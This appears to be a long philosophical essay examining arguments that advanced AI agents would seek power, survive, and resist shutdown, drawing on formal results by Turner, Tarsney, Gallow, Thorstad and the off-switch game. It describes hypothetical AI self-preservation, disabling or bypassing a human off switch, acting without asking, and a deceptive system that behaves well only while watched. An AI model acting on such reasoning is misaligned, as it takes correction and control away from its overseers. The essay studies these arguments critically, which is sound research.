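The general theorem applies whenever one state's options include a copy of another's, just as the choice between B and C includes a copy of having only A. For any reward function and any discount rate, the state with more options has more power than the other under at least as many relabellings of that function as it has less. Turner and colleagues use the same swapping argument to show that, if the environment meets some further conditions, moving towards more options is also the best action under most relabellings.

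"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies one of its theorems to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but allowing any reward function in place of the usual score. When a ghost kills the player, the game ends on a single screen that never changes, while a living player can settle into thousands of patterns of movement. For an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run, most ways of reassigning rewards among the game's states make it best not to die immediately, even though most reward functions don't resemble the original score. The same reasoning applies to a robot that people can shut down, if shutdown is a state it can't leave.

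The best action doesn't always lead to the state with more power. In one small environment with rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, the agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3. Moving to the less powerful state is best with probability 2/3, because the other move is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also assume an optimal policy and a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the results beyond optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

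### How large a majority

"Most" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent. To get a figure, suppose an agent must choose between two branches, one leading to a single fixed outcome and the other to a free choice among n different outcomes. The agent's utility for each outcome is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows these utilities but we don't.

There are n + 1 outcomes in total, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent takes the branch with the fixed outcome only if that outcome is its favourite, so it takes the larger branch with probability

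1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

With nine outcomes to choose from, that is 90 per cent.

The best of the n outcomes is also worth n/(n + 1) on average, compared with 0.5 for the fixed outcome. The chance that all n utilities are below some number x is xⁿ, so the chance that the highest exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the average of the highest, 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

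| Outcomes on the larger branch | Chance the agent takes it | Average utility of the best one | Average advantage over the fixed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.49 |

An agent with few options gains a lot from a few more, but the gains shrink as options accumulate. If each option's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of nine options is worth 0.9 on average, and the best of ninety-nine is worth 0.99. An agent that already has nine options would therefore gain only 0.09 on average from having ninety-nine, so it has much less reason to take a risk to get the extra ones.

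The 90 per cent figure doesn't require utilities to be uniformly distributed. If we squared every utility, most outcomes would become fairly poor and the best of nine would be worth only about 0.82 on average, but the agent would have the same favourite and make the same choice. The agent does need a single favourite, though. Suppose instead it gives one of the ten outcomes, picked at random, a utility of 0 and the other nine a utility of 1. If the fixed outcome is the bad one, the agent takes the larger branch. Otherwise both branches offer an outcome worth 1, so it can choose between them at random. Overall, it then takes the larger branch only 55 per cent of the time.

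### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney looks for results that don't assume uniform utilities or rewards collected step by step. He works with decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. From any point in the tree, each strategy the agent could follow gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of one and a 30 per cent chance of another. In this framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

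Since we may know nothing about the agent's final goals, Tarsney imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function picked at random. We pick it without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any utility function. The agent will almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others, and if two options are equally good, it chooses between them at random.

He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if an agent choosing between more power and less is at least as likely to choose more, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose more, and absolutely convergent if it chooses more with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every way of picking the utility function that meets the conditions above.

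There are several ways to say that one set of lotteries is larger than another. Tarsney compares four and proves a proposition about each.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | Weak | Strict | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | Every lottery the other position offers, and others too | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
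| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two cafés can illustrate inclusion. One serves soup and pasta, and the other serves soup, pasta and curry. A diner whose favourite is curry goes to the second café, while other diners have no reason to prefer either. If each dish is equally likely to be the favourite, a third of diners choose the longer menu for the curry and half of the rest choose it by chance, which makes two thirds. In the same way, an agent is more likely to choose more power, but not certain to.

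With interiority, a larger budget benefits every agent except one that is indifferent between all the outcomes. Suppose an agent with a small budget can raise the chance of any one of three outcomes to 40 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others. With a larger budget, it can raise the chance of its chosen outcome to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the larger budget increases its expected utility from 0.55 to 0.7. The size of the gain depends on the agent's utilities.

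Permuted inclusion applies to the fork with one outcome on one side and nine on the other. The single outcome is not among the nine, but if we relabel it as one of them, the larger branch includes it. Proposition 3 alone guarantees only that the agent takes the larger branch at least half the time.

Tarsney shows with an example why permuted inclusion can't guarantee more than half. Going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries:

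- a 1/3 chance of X, 1/2 of Y and 1/6 of Z
- a 1/6 chance of X, 2/3 of Y and 1/6 of Z

If we swap the labels X and Y, the lottery at the top becomes one of the two at the bottom, so going down gives more power. But every lottery gives the same chance of Z, so only the agent's preference between X and Y matters. An agent that prefers X goes up and one that prefers Y goes down, and each preference is equally likely. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

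Under permuted interiority, agents are again more likely to choose more power, but some still have good reason to refuse it. For example, one branch might offer an 80 per cent chance of A and 10 per cent each of B and C, while another lets the agent choose any lottery in which B has at least a 50 per cent chance. Swapping A and B in the first lottery puts it well inside that range, so the second branch gives more power. An agent that cares only about A will still prefer the first branch, because the second gives it at most a 50 per cent chance of A.

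The philosopher J. D. Gallow complains that if we define power as a cost-free ability to pursue one's ends, its usefulness follows trivially from the definition. Tarsney replies that an agent may also accept costs and risks to gain power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a fixed outcome worth 0.5 to it and a gamble that, if won, lets it choose among nine others, the best of which is worth 0.9. If losing is worth 0, the agent should gamble if its chance of losing is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

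### Survival, information and resources

An agent that has been destroyed has only one lottery left: whatever happens without it. Tarsney supposes that it could usually have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. If so, survival gives it more power by inclusion, and typically by interiority too. The supposition could fail if the agent's mere existence had effects, such as frightening its neighbours into arming themselves.

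Information counts as power because an agent can always ignore it. The walker with the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 when the chance of rain was 0.6. With a free and perfectly reliable forecast, the walker can carry the umbrella only when it is going to rain, which raises their expected utility to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A walker who ignores the forecast still has 5. Tarsney relates this to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which states that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Bostrom adds that information is worth nothing if it won't affect any decision, and that the theory is idealised because it assumes other agents can't see what this one knows.

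Resources such as money, energy and computing power fit interiority best, as in the example of the larger budget. Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous because it assumes that more resources would help with any goal. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors. A warehouse full of superconductors would be of little direct use to it, though it might be able to sell them.

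Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent with no competitors could still have reason to acquire more computers than it needs to run its own mind. He considers an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. If it could build self-replicating spacecraft, it could colonise much of the reachable universe after one successful launch. It could use the extra matter to compute better plans for the planet or to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might help only slightly, but it would also take very little effort. An agent without such technology might sensibly stay at home.

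### Wanting power without enjoying it

Under all of these arguments, a superintelligent agent could collect power without wanting it for its own sake and without the human wish to dominate other people. Arbital compares assuming otherwise to concluding that everybody on an aeroplane must love buying plane tickets, when the passengers bought them because they wanted to go somewhere.

Such an agent would also give up power if that served its goal. Similarly, a strong chess program usually protects its pawns because they help it win, but it will sacrifice one whenever that makes checkmate more likely. Arbital acknowledges that some ways of developing AI could produce an agent that also wants something useful for its own sake, much as natural selection gave humans curiosity in addition to a practical need for information.

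These arguments imply that a superintelligent version of the Bing chatbot with almost any lasting goal would have some reason to seek power, whether or not the chatbot really wanted to be powerful when it wrote that it did.

One person can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, though nobody is in charge. If they wanted different toppings and wouldn't defer, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it. A chess robot that wanted a city's entire electricity supply for calculating moves would be in the same kind of conflict with everyone who needed the electricity for heating, even if the robot had no interest in giving them orders.

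## Whether useful power would be pursued, and for how long

More electricity would help a chess robot calculate its moves. Whether the robot would try to get more is another matter, and so is whether it would carry on until the city had none left. Thorstad argues that people who fear power-seeking machines need three separate claims:

1. Power would help many different agents to achieve their goals.
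2. Many different agents would be likely to seek power.
3. They would be likely to seek so much that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that being a billionaire might be very useful, but trying to become one would take too much time and might well fail.

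One might reply that a superintelligent agent could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so any claim about drawbacks is a claim about the agent's desires, and the orthogonality thesis should make us wary of such claims. This seems only half right, because the drawbacks also depend on the agent's skill. What a burglar gives up by spending an hour on a burglary depends on what else he wanted to do with the hour, but his skill affects how many hours the burglary takes and how likely he is to get caught.

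### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose final goals we know nothing about. Some goals would give her no reason to seek power. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or develop new technology would only delay her.

The agent might even have a reason to let her goal change. Suppose she wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes her goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right one changes it back. To keep her original goal, she would have to avoid the left button entirely, so she achieves more of that goal by letting it switch back and forth.

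Examples like these prove only that there are exceptions, which Bostrom had already accepted. To find out what is likely, Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, giving each complete way the world could turn out a number for how much she wants it. Gallow assumes that these numbers have the same average for every world, that each is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that they are independent, so we can't use how much she wants one world to predict how much she wants another.

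With desires like these, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If her only options are to keep calculating digits of pi or to stop and turn humanity's atoms into something else, she has a one-half probability of choosing each. A one-half chance of the second is not reassuring, but it isn't a bias towards power. With more options the probabilities can differ, but in a choice between n acts, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

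Gallow does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known outcome, and two others each lead to a coin toss between two outcomes. The known outcome could be anything from wonderful to dreadful for Sia, whereas a coin toss usually mixes something better with something worse. The certain act is therefore more often the best of the three, and more often the worst. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, our uncertainty about an act's expected utility is proportional to

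√(Σ P(W)²), summed over every world W that the act might lead to

This is 1 for the certain act and about 0.71 for each coin toss. Sia then chooses the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. Gallow sees no reason to think the items on Bostrom's list generally leave less to chance. Cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance, because Sia can't yet foresee what she would do once she was cleverer.

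She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between a and b, but could first change herself so that she is certain to choose a. If she doesn't change, she can have whichever she now prefers. Staying unchanged gives her access to two of the three possible results, so if each is equally likely to be her favourite, she stays unchanged two thirds of the time.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes on ten days, she waits nine times out of ten, like the agent choosing between one fixed outcome and nine others. But this isn't a bias towards staying alive. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again.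 Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

It also doesn't follow that Sia would want to get rid of people. Humans might limit her choices by threatening her, but dealing with other agents also creates choices, so she might have fewer without them.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Even if there is a bias towards an act, that act may still be improbable. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

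### Why the results seem to conflict

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, while Tarsney counts survival as a form of power that random agents favour, because they define outcomes differently. For Tarsney, an agent that survives and does nothing can usually get the same lottery over outcomes as one that dies. Gallow's worlds include the act that the agent, Sia, chose, so surviving and doing nothing never leads to quite the same world as dying, and she may care about the difference. When her desires are random, she is as likely to prefer dying as she is to prefer surviving and doing nothing.

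Gallow is right that a real agent could care about how a result came about. But an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is indifferent between two histories that produce the same number. Most goals we can put into words don't depend on nearly any of the details of how they are achieved. Gallow's random draw of goals gives such goals no special weight, so it is a poor guide to an agent that wants a particular result.

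A reader of Gallow's draft raised a different objection in an online discussion. Even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, she will probably begin by improving her technology if nearly all her best plans begin that way. Gallow replied that Sia is biased towards such plans because they are more numerous, and against them because they leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger.

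The reader then suggested a case in which better technology adds no options but makes each action ten times as strong. The result depends on whether Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. The difference is like that between choosing from twenty campsites in a single field and choosing from twenty scattered across a country. If how much you like a site is unrelated to how much you like its neighbours, it doesn't matter which set you choose from. But if sites close together are almost equally good, the field is in effect one option, and the best of the scattered sites will beat it about 95 per cent of the time.

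Desires of the second kind seem more realistic, since an agent that loves a world with a billion paperclips will probably also like a world with a billion and one. Power is useful to such agents because it enables them to bring about very different worlds.

### Whether relabelled goals describe a real agent

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more power under most ways of relabelling the rewards. Thorstad's first objection is "premise shifting". He argues that the theorem supports the claim that agents would tend to avoid shutdown, but not the claim that needs support, which is that they would seek to disempower humanity. An agent might resist shutdown because it wants to go on saving whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for it.

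Avoiding shutdown is different from gaining power over people, though the difference might be small in practice. If people were determined to switch a machine off, it could need a good deal of control over them to resist, but it might need very little if it could copy itself to another computer.

His next objection is a variant of the shutdown problem. Designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. It might count sheep there, for example. Suppose Dreamland has ninety states, the rest of the world has nine, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent then has a ten in eleven chance of choosing Dreamland. So if counting options predicts behaviour, designers could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland.

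Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the obvious reply that a sensible agent would regard counting one sheep as much the same as counting another, but he thinks it undermines the original argument. If an agent would treat ninety states as one, we can't infer much about its behaviour from shutdown being modelled as a single state.

Defenders of the theorem could say that we should count only differences an agent might care about, and that there are more of these among people, planets and factories than among sheep. I think most readers would agree. But deciding which differences count requires a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to work without one.

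Thorstad's most general objection is that relabelled goals are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the goals it has. He considers helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them he values a crime most. This doesn't mean he was likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't make all 24 equally likely. Adding more crimes would produce many more criminal relabellings without making him any more dangerous.

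This seems right as a warning to readers of the mathematics, because a share of relabellings is a probability only if the process that produced the agent was equally likely to produce each one. It would be unfair as a criticism of the mathematics itself, since Turner and colleagues say they expect future work to extend their theory to learned, real-world policies.

An agent that wants power may also want things that limit how far it pursues power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an agent to a state that seeks power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people in other countries. How much such care would protect others depends on how much the agent stands to gain.

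### Goals that training could produce

Training may not completely determine a machine's goals, even though engineers don't choose them at random. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end had fit the training equally well.

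In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals that would produce an agent's behaviour in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random, then consider an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on.

Training doesn't determine how much the agent values states it has never visited, so we can swap the rewards of those states and the goal will still be compatible with training. Suppose a goal makes shutdown best, and we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. The agent could collect the shutdown reward only once, but after the swap it can collect the same amount repeatedly by carrying on, so shutdown is a mistake under the new goal. If there are n states suitable for such a swap, every goal that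 favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on.

The agent also has to care enough about the future. Suppose it can reach a pleasant room on its third step and then stay there. With a discount rate of 0.9, its visits to the room are worth 8.1 times the room's reward in total, while shutdown is worth one times its own reward. With a discount rate of 0.5, the visits are worth only half the room's reward, so the swap no longer guarantees that carrying on is better.

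Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. Two seem especially strong. They assume that no state from training can be reached from the new situation, but an office assistant that moves from testing to real work will still come across emails, calendars and people. They also assume that no reward is negative, but an agent that found every state except shutdown unpleasant would switch itself off as soon as it could. Because they assume that training picks a compatible goal at random, Thorstad's complaint still applies, though to a much smaller set of goals.

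Training might also favour some compatible goals over others, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how it could reinforce a harmful, far-reaching one. A system with such a goal might predict that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour, and so behave well while they were watching. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goal that had led it to behave well. Once the system noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. This could happen only to a system that already had such a goal and understood its own situation.

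Thorstad expects training to push the other way. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. He takes this as evidence that capable systems won't interpret their instructions as crudely as older examples suggest. The refusal is some evidence of what the model understands, but only weak evidence of its motives, since a system hiding a harmful goal would give the same answer.

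### Why no complete ranking of power works

Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of situations by how much power they offer lets us predict that the agent will usually choose the higher-ranked one.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two abilities. With a veto, it can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9. With a boost, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

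An easily pleased agent gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the tenth a utility of 0. With the veto, it can rule out the bad outcome and guarantee itself a utility of 1. With the boost, its expected utility is only 11/12, because the bad outcome could still happen. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. The veto gives it a 1/9 chance of the outcome it wants, and the boost gives it a 3/12 chance.

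| Agent's utilities | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12, or 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9, or 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |
| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.55 on average | 0.57 on average |

The easily pleased agent is happy with every outcome but one, while the other agent gets much value from only one outcome. We can't rank the veto or the boost higher for every population, because agents of the first kind would be more likely to choose the veto and agents of the second kind the boost. We can't call the two equal either, because each would then have to be at least as likely a choice as the other in every population. Tarsney's definition of a random agent doesn't let us rule out any utility function completely, but it does allow populations that consist almost entirely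 of one kind of agent.

We can make a prediction if we assume more about the agent. When utilities are independent and uniform, as in the last row of the table, about 89 per cent of agents prefer the boost. But that figure depends on the assumption about their goals and doesn't follow from the idea of power alone.

### When almost everything is within reach

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can choose its favourite outcome, so no position offers a higher expected utility, whether the agent is easily pleased or hard to please. Real agents will never have that much power, but being able to bring about nearly anything with near certainty is nearly as attractive, because small changes in probability change expected utility only slightly.

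How much an agent would risk for power depends on what it already has. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.3, it should try for power when its chance of success is above about 30 per cent, but if they are worth 0.9, the chance must be above about 91 per cent. A contented agent might therefore leave us alone when a frustrated one would not, even if both valued power equally.

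An agent's chance of successfully seizing power also depends on the other agents around it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* holds that a takeover attempt is rational only if the agent has a realistic chance of success, the right capacity for planning and the right kind of goals. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what future agents will do if they live among many others of similar strength, as people do now. Seeking power would then be risky and would mean giving up some attractive things, such as a quiet private life.

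These points weaken the prediction that a superintelligent agent would seek control over humanity, but they don't make it safe to assume that it wouldn't. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first such agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### After the agent has control

Suppose an agent became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level of control with no rival able to oppose it. If its power were absolute, it would have no more power to gain. But its power would fall somewhat short of that, so the question is what additional power would be worth to it.

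In the model where an agent picks the best of n options with independent, uniform utilities, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average. One more option adds

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

The second option adds 1/6, the tenth adds 1/110, and the hundredth adds only 1/10,100. If acquiring each option reduced the agent's utility by 0.001, it would stop at 31. If a cleverer agent lost only a thousandth as much utility per option, it would stop at 999. Greater skill would lead an agent to acquire more power before stopping, but it would still stop as long as acquiring each option reduced its utility by some fixed amount.

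How long an agent pursues power depends as much on what else it could do with its time and materials as on the shrinking benefit of more power. An agent with several goals soon has better uses for them than a tiny gain in power, but an agent with a single goal may have no other projects. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips keeps checking them because it has nothing else to do, and for the same reason it might keep acquiring power long after the benefit had become negligible. A goal that can be satisfied is therefore not enough for safety, because the agent also needs some reason to stop.

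Some goals can always be furthered with more resources. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each as much as the last, would value the thousandth planet as much as the first. If a spacecraft takes a million paperclips' worth of metal to build and brings back enough for a billion, it is worth launching however many paperclips there are already. Such an agent would keep seeking power as long as there was matter within reach. But it would have to stop eventually, because its factories and spacecraft are made of metal too, and at some point it would get more paperclips by melting them down than by using them.

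Modest goals can require a lot of power if they last long enough. Imagine an agent that wants only to keep one museum standing for a million years. Looking after the building takes very little in an ordinary year. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something destroys the museum, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the whole period. Reducing the yearly risk to one in ten million raises this to about 90 per cent. To do that, the agent might have to watch for asteroids and for people who want to use the site for something else. It would have good reason to build up defences early and maintain them for a very long time.

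## Freedom as open options, non-interference and independence

An agent that had to keep a museum standing for a million years would want several ways of putting out a fire, and would want nobody to stop it from using them. It might also want nobody to be able to stop it, even people who had no intention of trying. Each of these is a desire for freedom, but an agent could have any one without the others.

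### Having many options

Players of the board game Othello got better once they noticed the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Other things being equal, more moves are better, even before the player knows which one will be needed. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, see the same pattern in a chimpanzee's social rank and a person's bank balance, and they propose a general measure of it. It doesn't refer to anything the agent wants:

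empowerment = max I(A; S), over all the ways the agent could choose its acts

A is a sequence of acts and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits the sensor reading reveals about the acts. Information theorists call its maximum the capacity of the channel, which here runs from the agent's acts to its own later observations.

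Suppose a robot has eight buttons and presses one. If each button lights a different lamp, the robot can produce eight different readings, and its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all eight buttons light the same lamp, its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the robot can't see the lamps, because only effects the agent can perceive count. Klyubin and colleagues mention that a neurosurgeon might see you making a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result.

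Empowerment counts any effect the agent can sense, whether or not it is useful. A creature living in total darkness gains no empowerment from its eyes unless it can make a flash that they detect, and the flash counts even if it doesn't help the creature do anything. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person can have high empowerment without being able to achieve any of their goals. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot assistant decides which controls will work. With one setting, the person can flip one of seven switches at each move, or none. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches don't help with any of the goals. With the other setting, the switches don't work and the person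 can reach any goal at any of the three moves. There are only 13 possible histories, counting the one where the person never moves towards a goal, so empowerment is about 3.7 bits, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first setting.

The two measures agree more often in environments that weren't designed to make them disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations. Their figures imply that empowerment and the ability to achieve goals rank two random situations from the same environment in the same order about 79 per cent of the time. However, every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and that it can give two states the same score even when one allows more control over what happens along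 the way.

A superintelligent agent would therefore have little reason to seek empowerment as such. It would want options that might serve its goals, though even this is easy to overstate, because the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Tarsney are about agents whose goals are unknown to us but known to the agents themselves. A diner who loves curry goes to the café with the longer menu, but she wouldn't mind if the cook removed every other dish.

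An agent has a reason to keep options open when it doesn't yet know which will turn out best. Suppose a flexible train ticket costs £20 more than a fixed one, and a traveller with a fixed ticket loses £100 if her plans change. The flexible ticket is worth buying if the chance of a change is above 20 per cent. A traveller who could predict her own week almost perfectly would hardly ever buy one. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at using its options, but it also reduces the number it needs to keep in reserve, at least when no agent as clever as itself is trying to surprise it.

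An agent could want open options as an end. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) studies simulated agents whose only goal is empowerment, which measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. A superintelligent version might therefore seek a position with many options and use one only if it led to a position with at least as many.

Solitude would not affect this goal much, because the definition mentions only the agent's actions, its sensors and the world between them. The definition is harder to apply when other agents are present. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formulation is for one agent and doesn't extend directly to several that affect one another.

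### Not being interfered with

Someone can have many options and still have a neighbour who keeps stopping her from taking them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called freedom from such obstruction "negative liberty". He contrasted it with positive liberty, which is roughly being in charge of oneself. Totschnig expects intelligent machines to be free to revise their own ends, which is closer to positive liberty.

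Interference can help an agent, even one that already has a plan, if the other party knows something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when it does. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has thought of an action, and it can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it by switching the robot off.

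Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. If the human knows the action's value and vetoes it only when it is bad, proposing it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore does better with the off switch working than with it disabled.

Now let p be the robot's probability that the act is good, and e the chance that the human makes the wrong decision, whether the act is good or bad. Acting alone is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). With a veto, a good act goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the proposal is worth

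10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

| Robot's probability that the act is good | Acting alone | Veto, human never errs | Veto, human errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that thinks the act is probably good should accept the veto if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is (e < 1 − p). In the last row the robot is already certain, so the veto can only leave it worse off. With a human who errs one time in ten, it is worse off by 1.

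Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human never errs, the robot never loses by leaving its off switch alone, and it gains if it thinks its act could be either good or bad. They make an exception for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't show the child a big red off button, because it knows well enough what it ought to do and the toddler doesn't know when to press.

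A superintelligent agent might consider our answers no more reliable than a toddler's. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small error rate can be enough to make an agent act without asking. An assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable, but only 40.5 − 41e if there is a chance e that it is misleading, because Rob misheard or because she was lying to herself. Once e is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

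Neth points out that Rob would still be glad to hear Alice's opinion. With a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, being bound by it is worth about 39.7, while hearing it and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered. So an agent that wants to learn from us won't necessarily obey us. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. A superintelligent agent would presumably have plenty of other sources.

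Telling people more about what the machine is doing may not fix this. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes cases where both sides have private information and giving the human better information makes the assistant leave fewer decisions to her. Designers could also make the machine less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it more willing to accept a veto but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

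All these machines care about what humans want. An agent that wants only paperclips has no such reason to accept a veto, because people would decide whether to switch it off based on their own interests, from which it could learn little about making more paperclips. To that agent, the person at the switch would be just a hazard. It might still accept some interference in return for something else, as a bank accepts auditors because customers wouldn't otherwise deposit their money. Non-interference is useful to a very wide range of agents, but only when the interference is badly informed or serves a different goal, and when the agent wouldn't lose too much by getting rid of it.

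An agent could also value being left alone as an end in itself. In the first row of the table, a perfectly informed human offers the robot a gain of 5. If the robot understood the game and would lose nothing else by accepting, refusing the offer would show this preference, because the robot would be giving up 5 to avoid interference.

If the agent were alone, nobody could interfere with it. An avalanche might block its road, but Berlin's idea of freedom concerns obstruction by other agents. The agent's want for non-interference would be satisfied and would not prompt it to do anything, like Ruth's wish to work for herself.

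### Having no master

A slave with a lazy or kindly master may be able to do as he likes for years. Philosophers in the republican tradition of self-governing citizens say that he is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. In Philip Pettit's version, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without being forced to take account of the other's interests.

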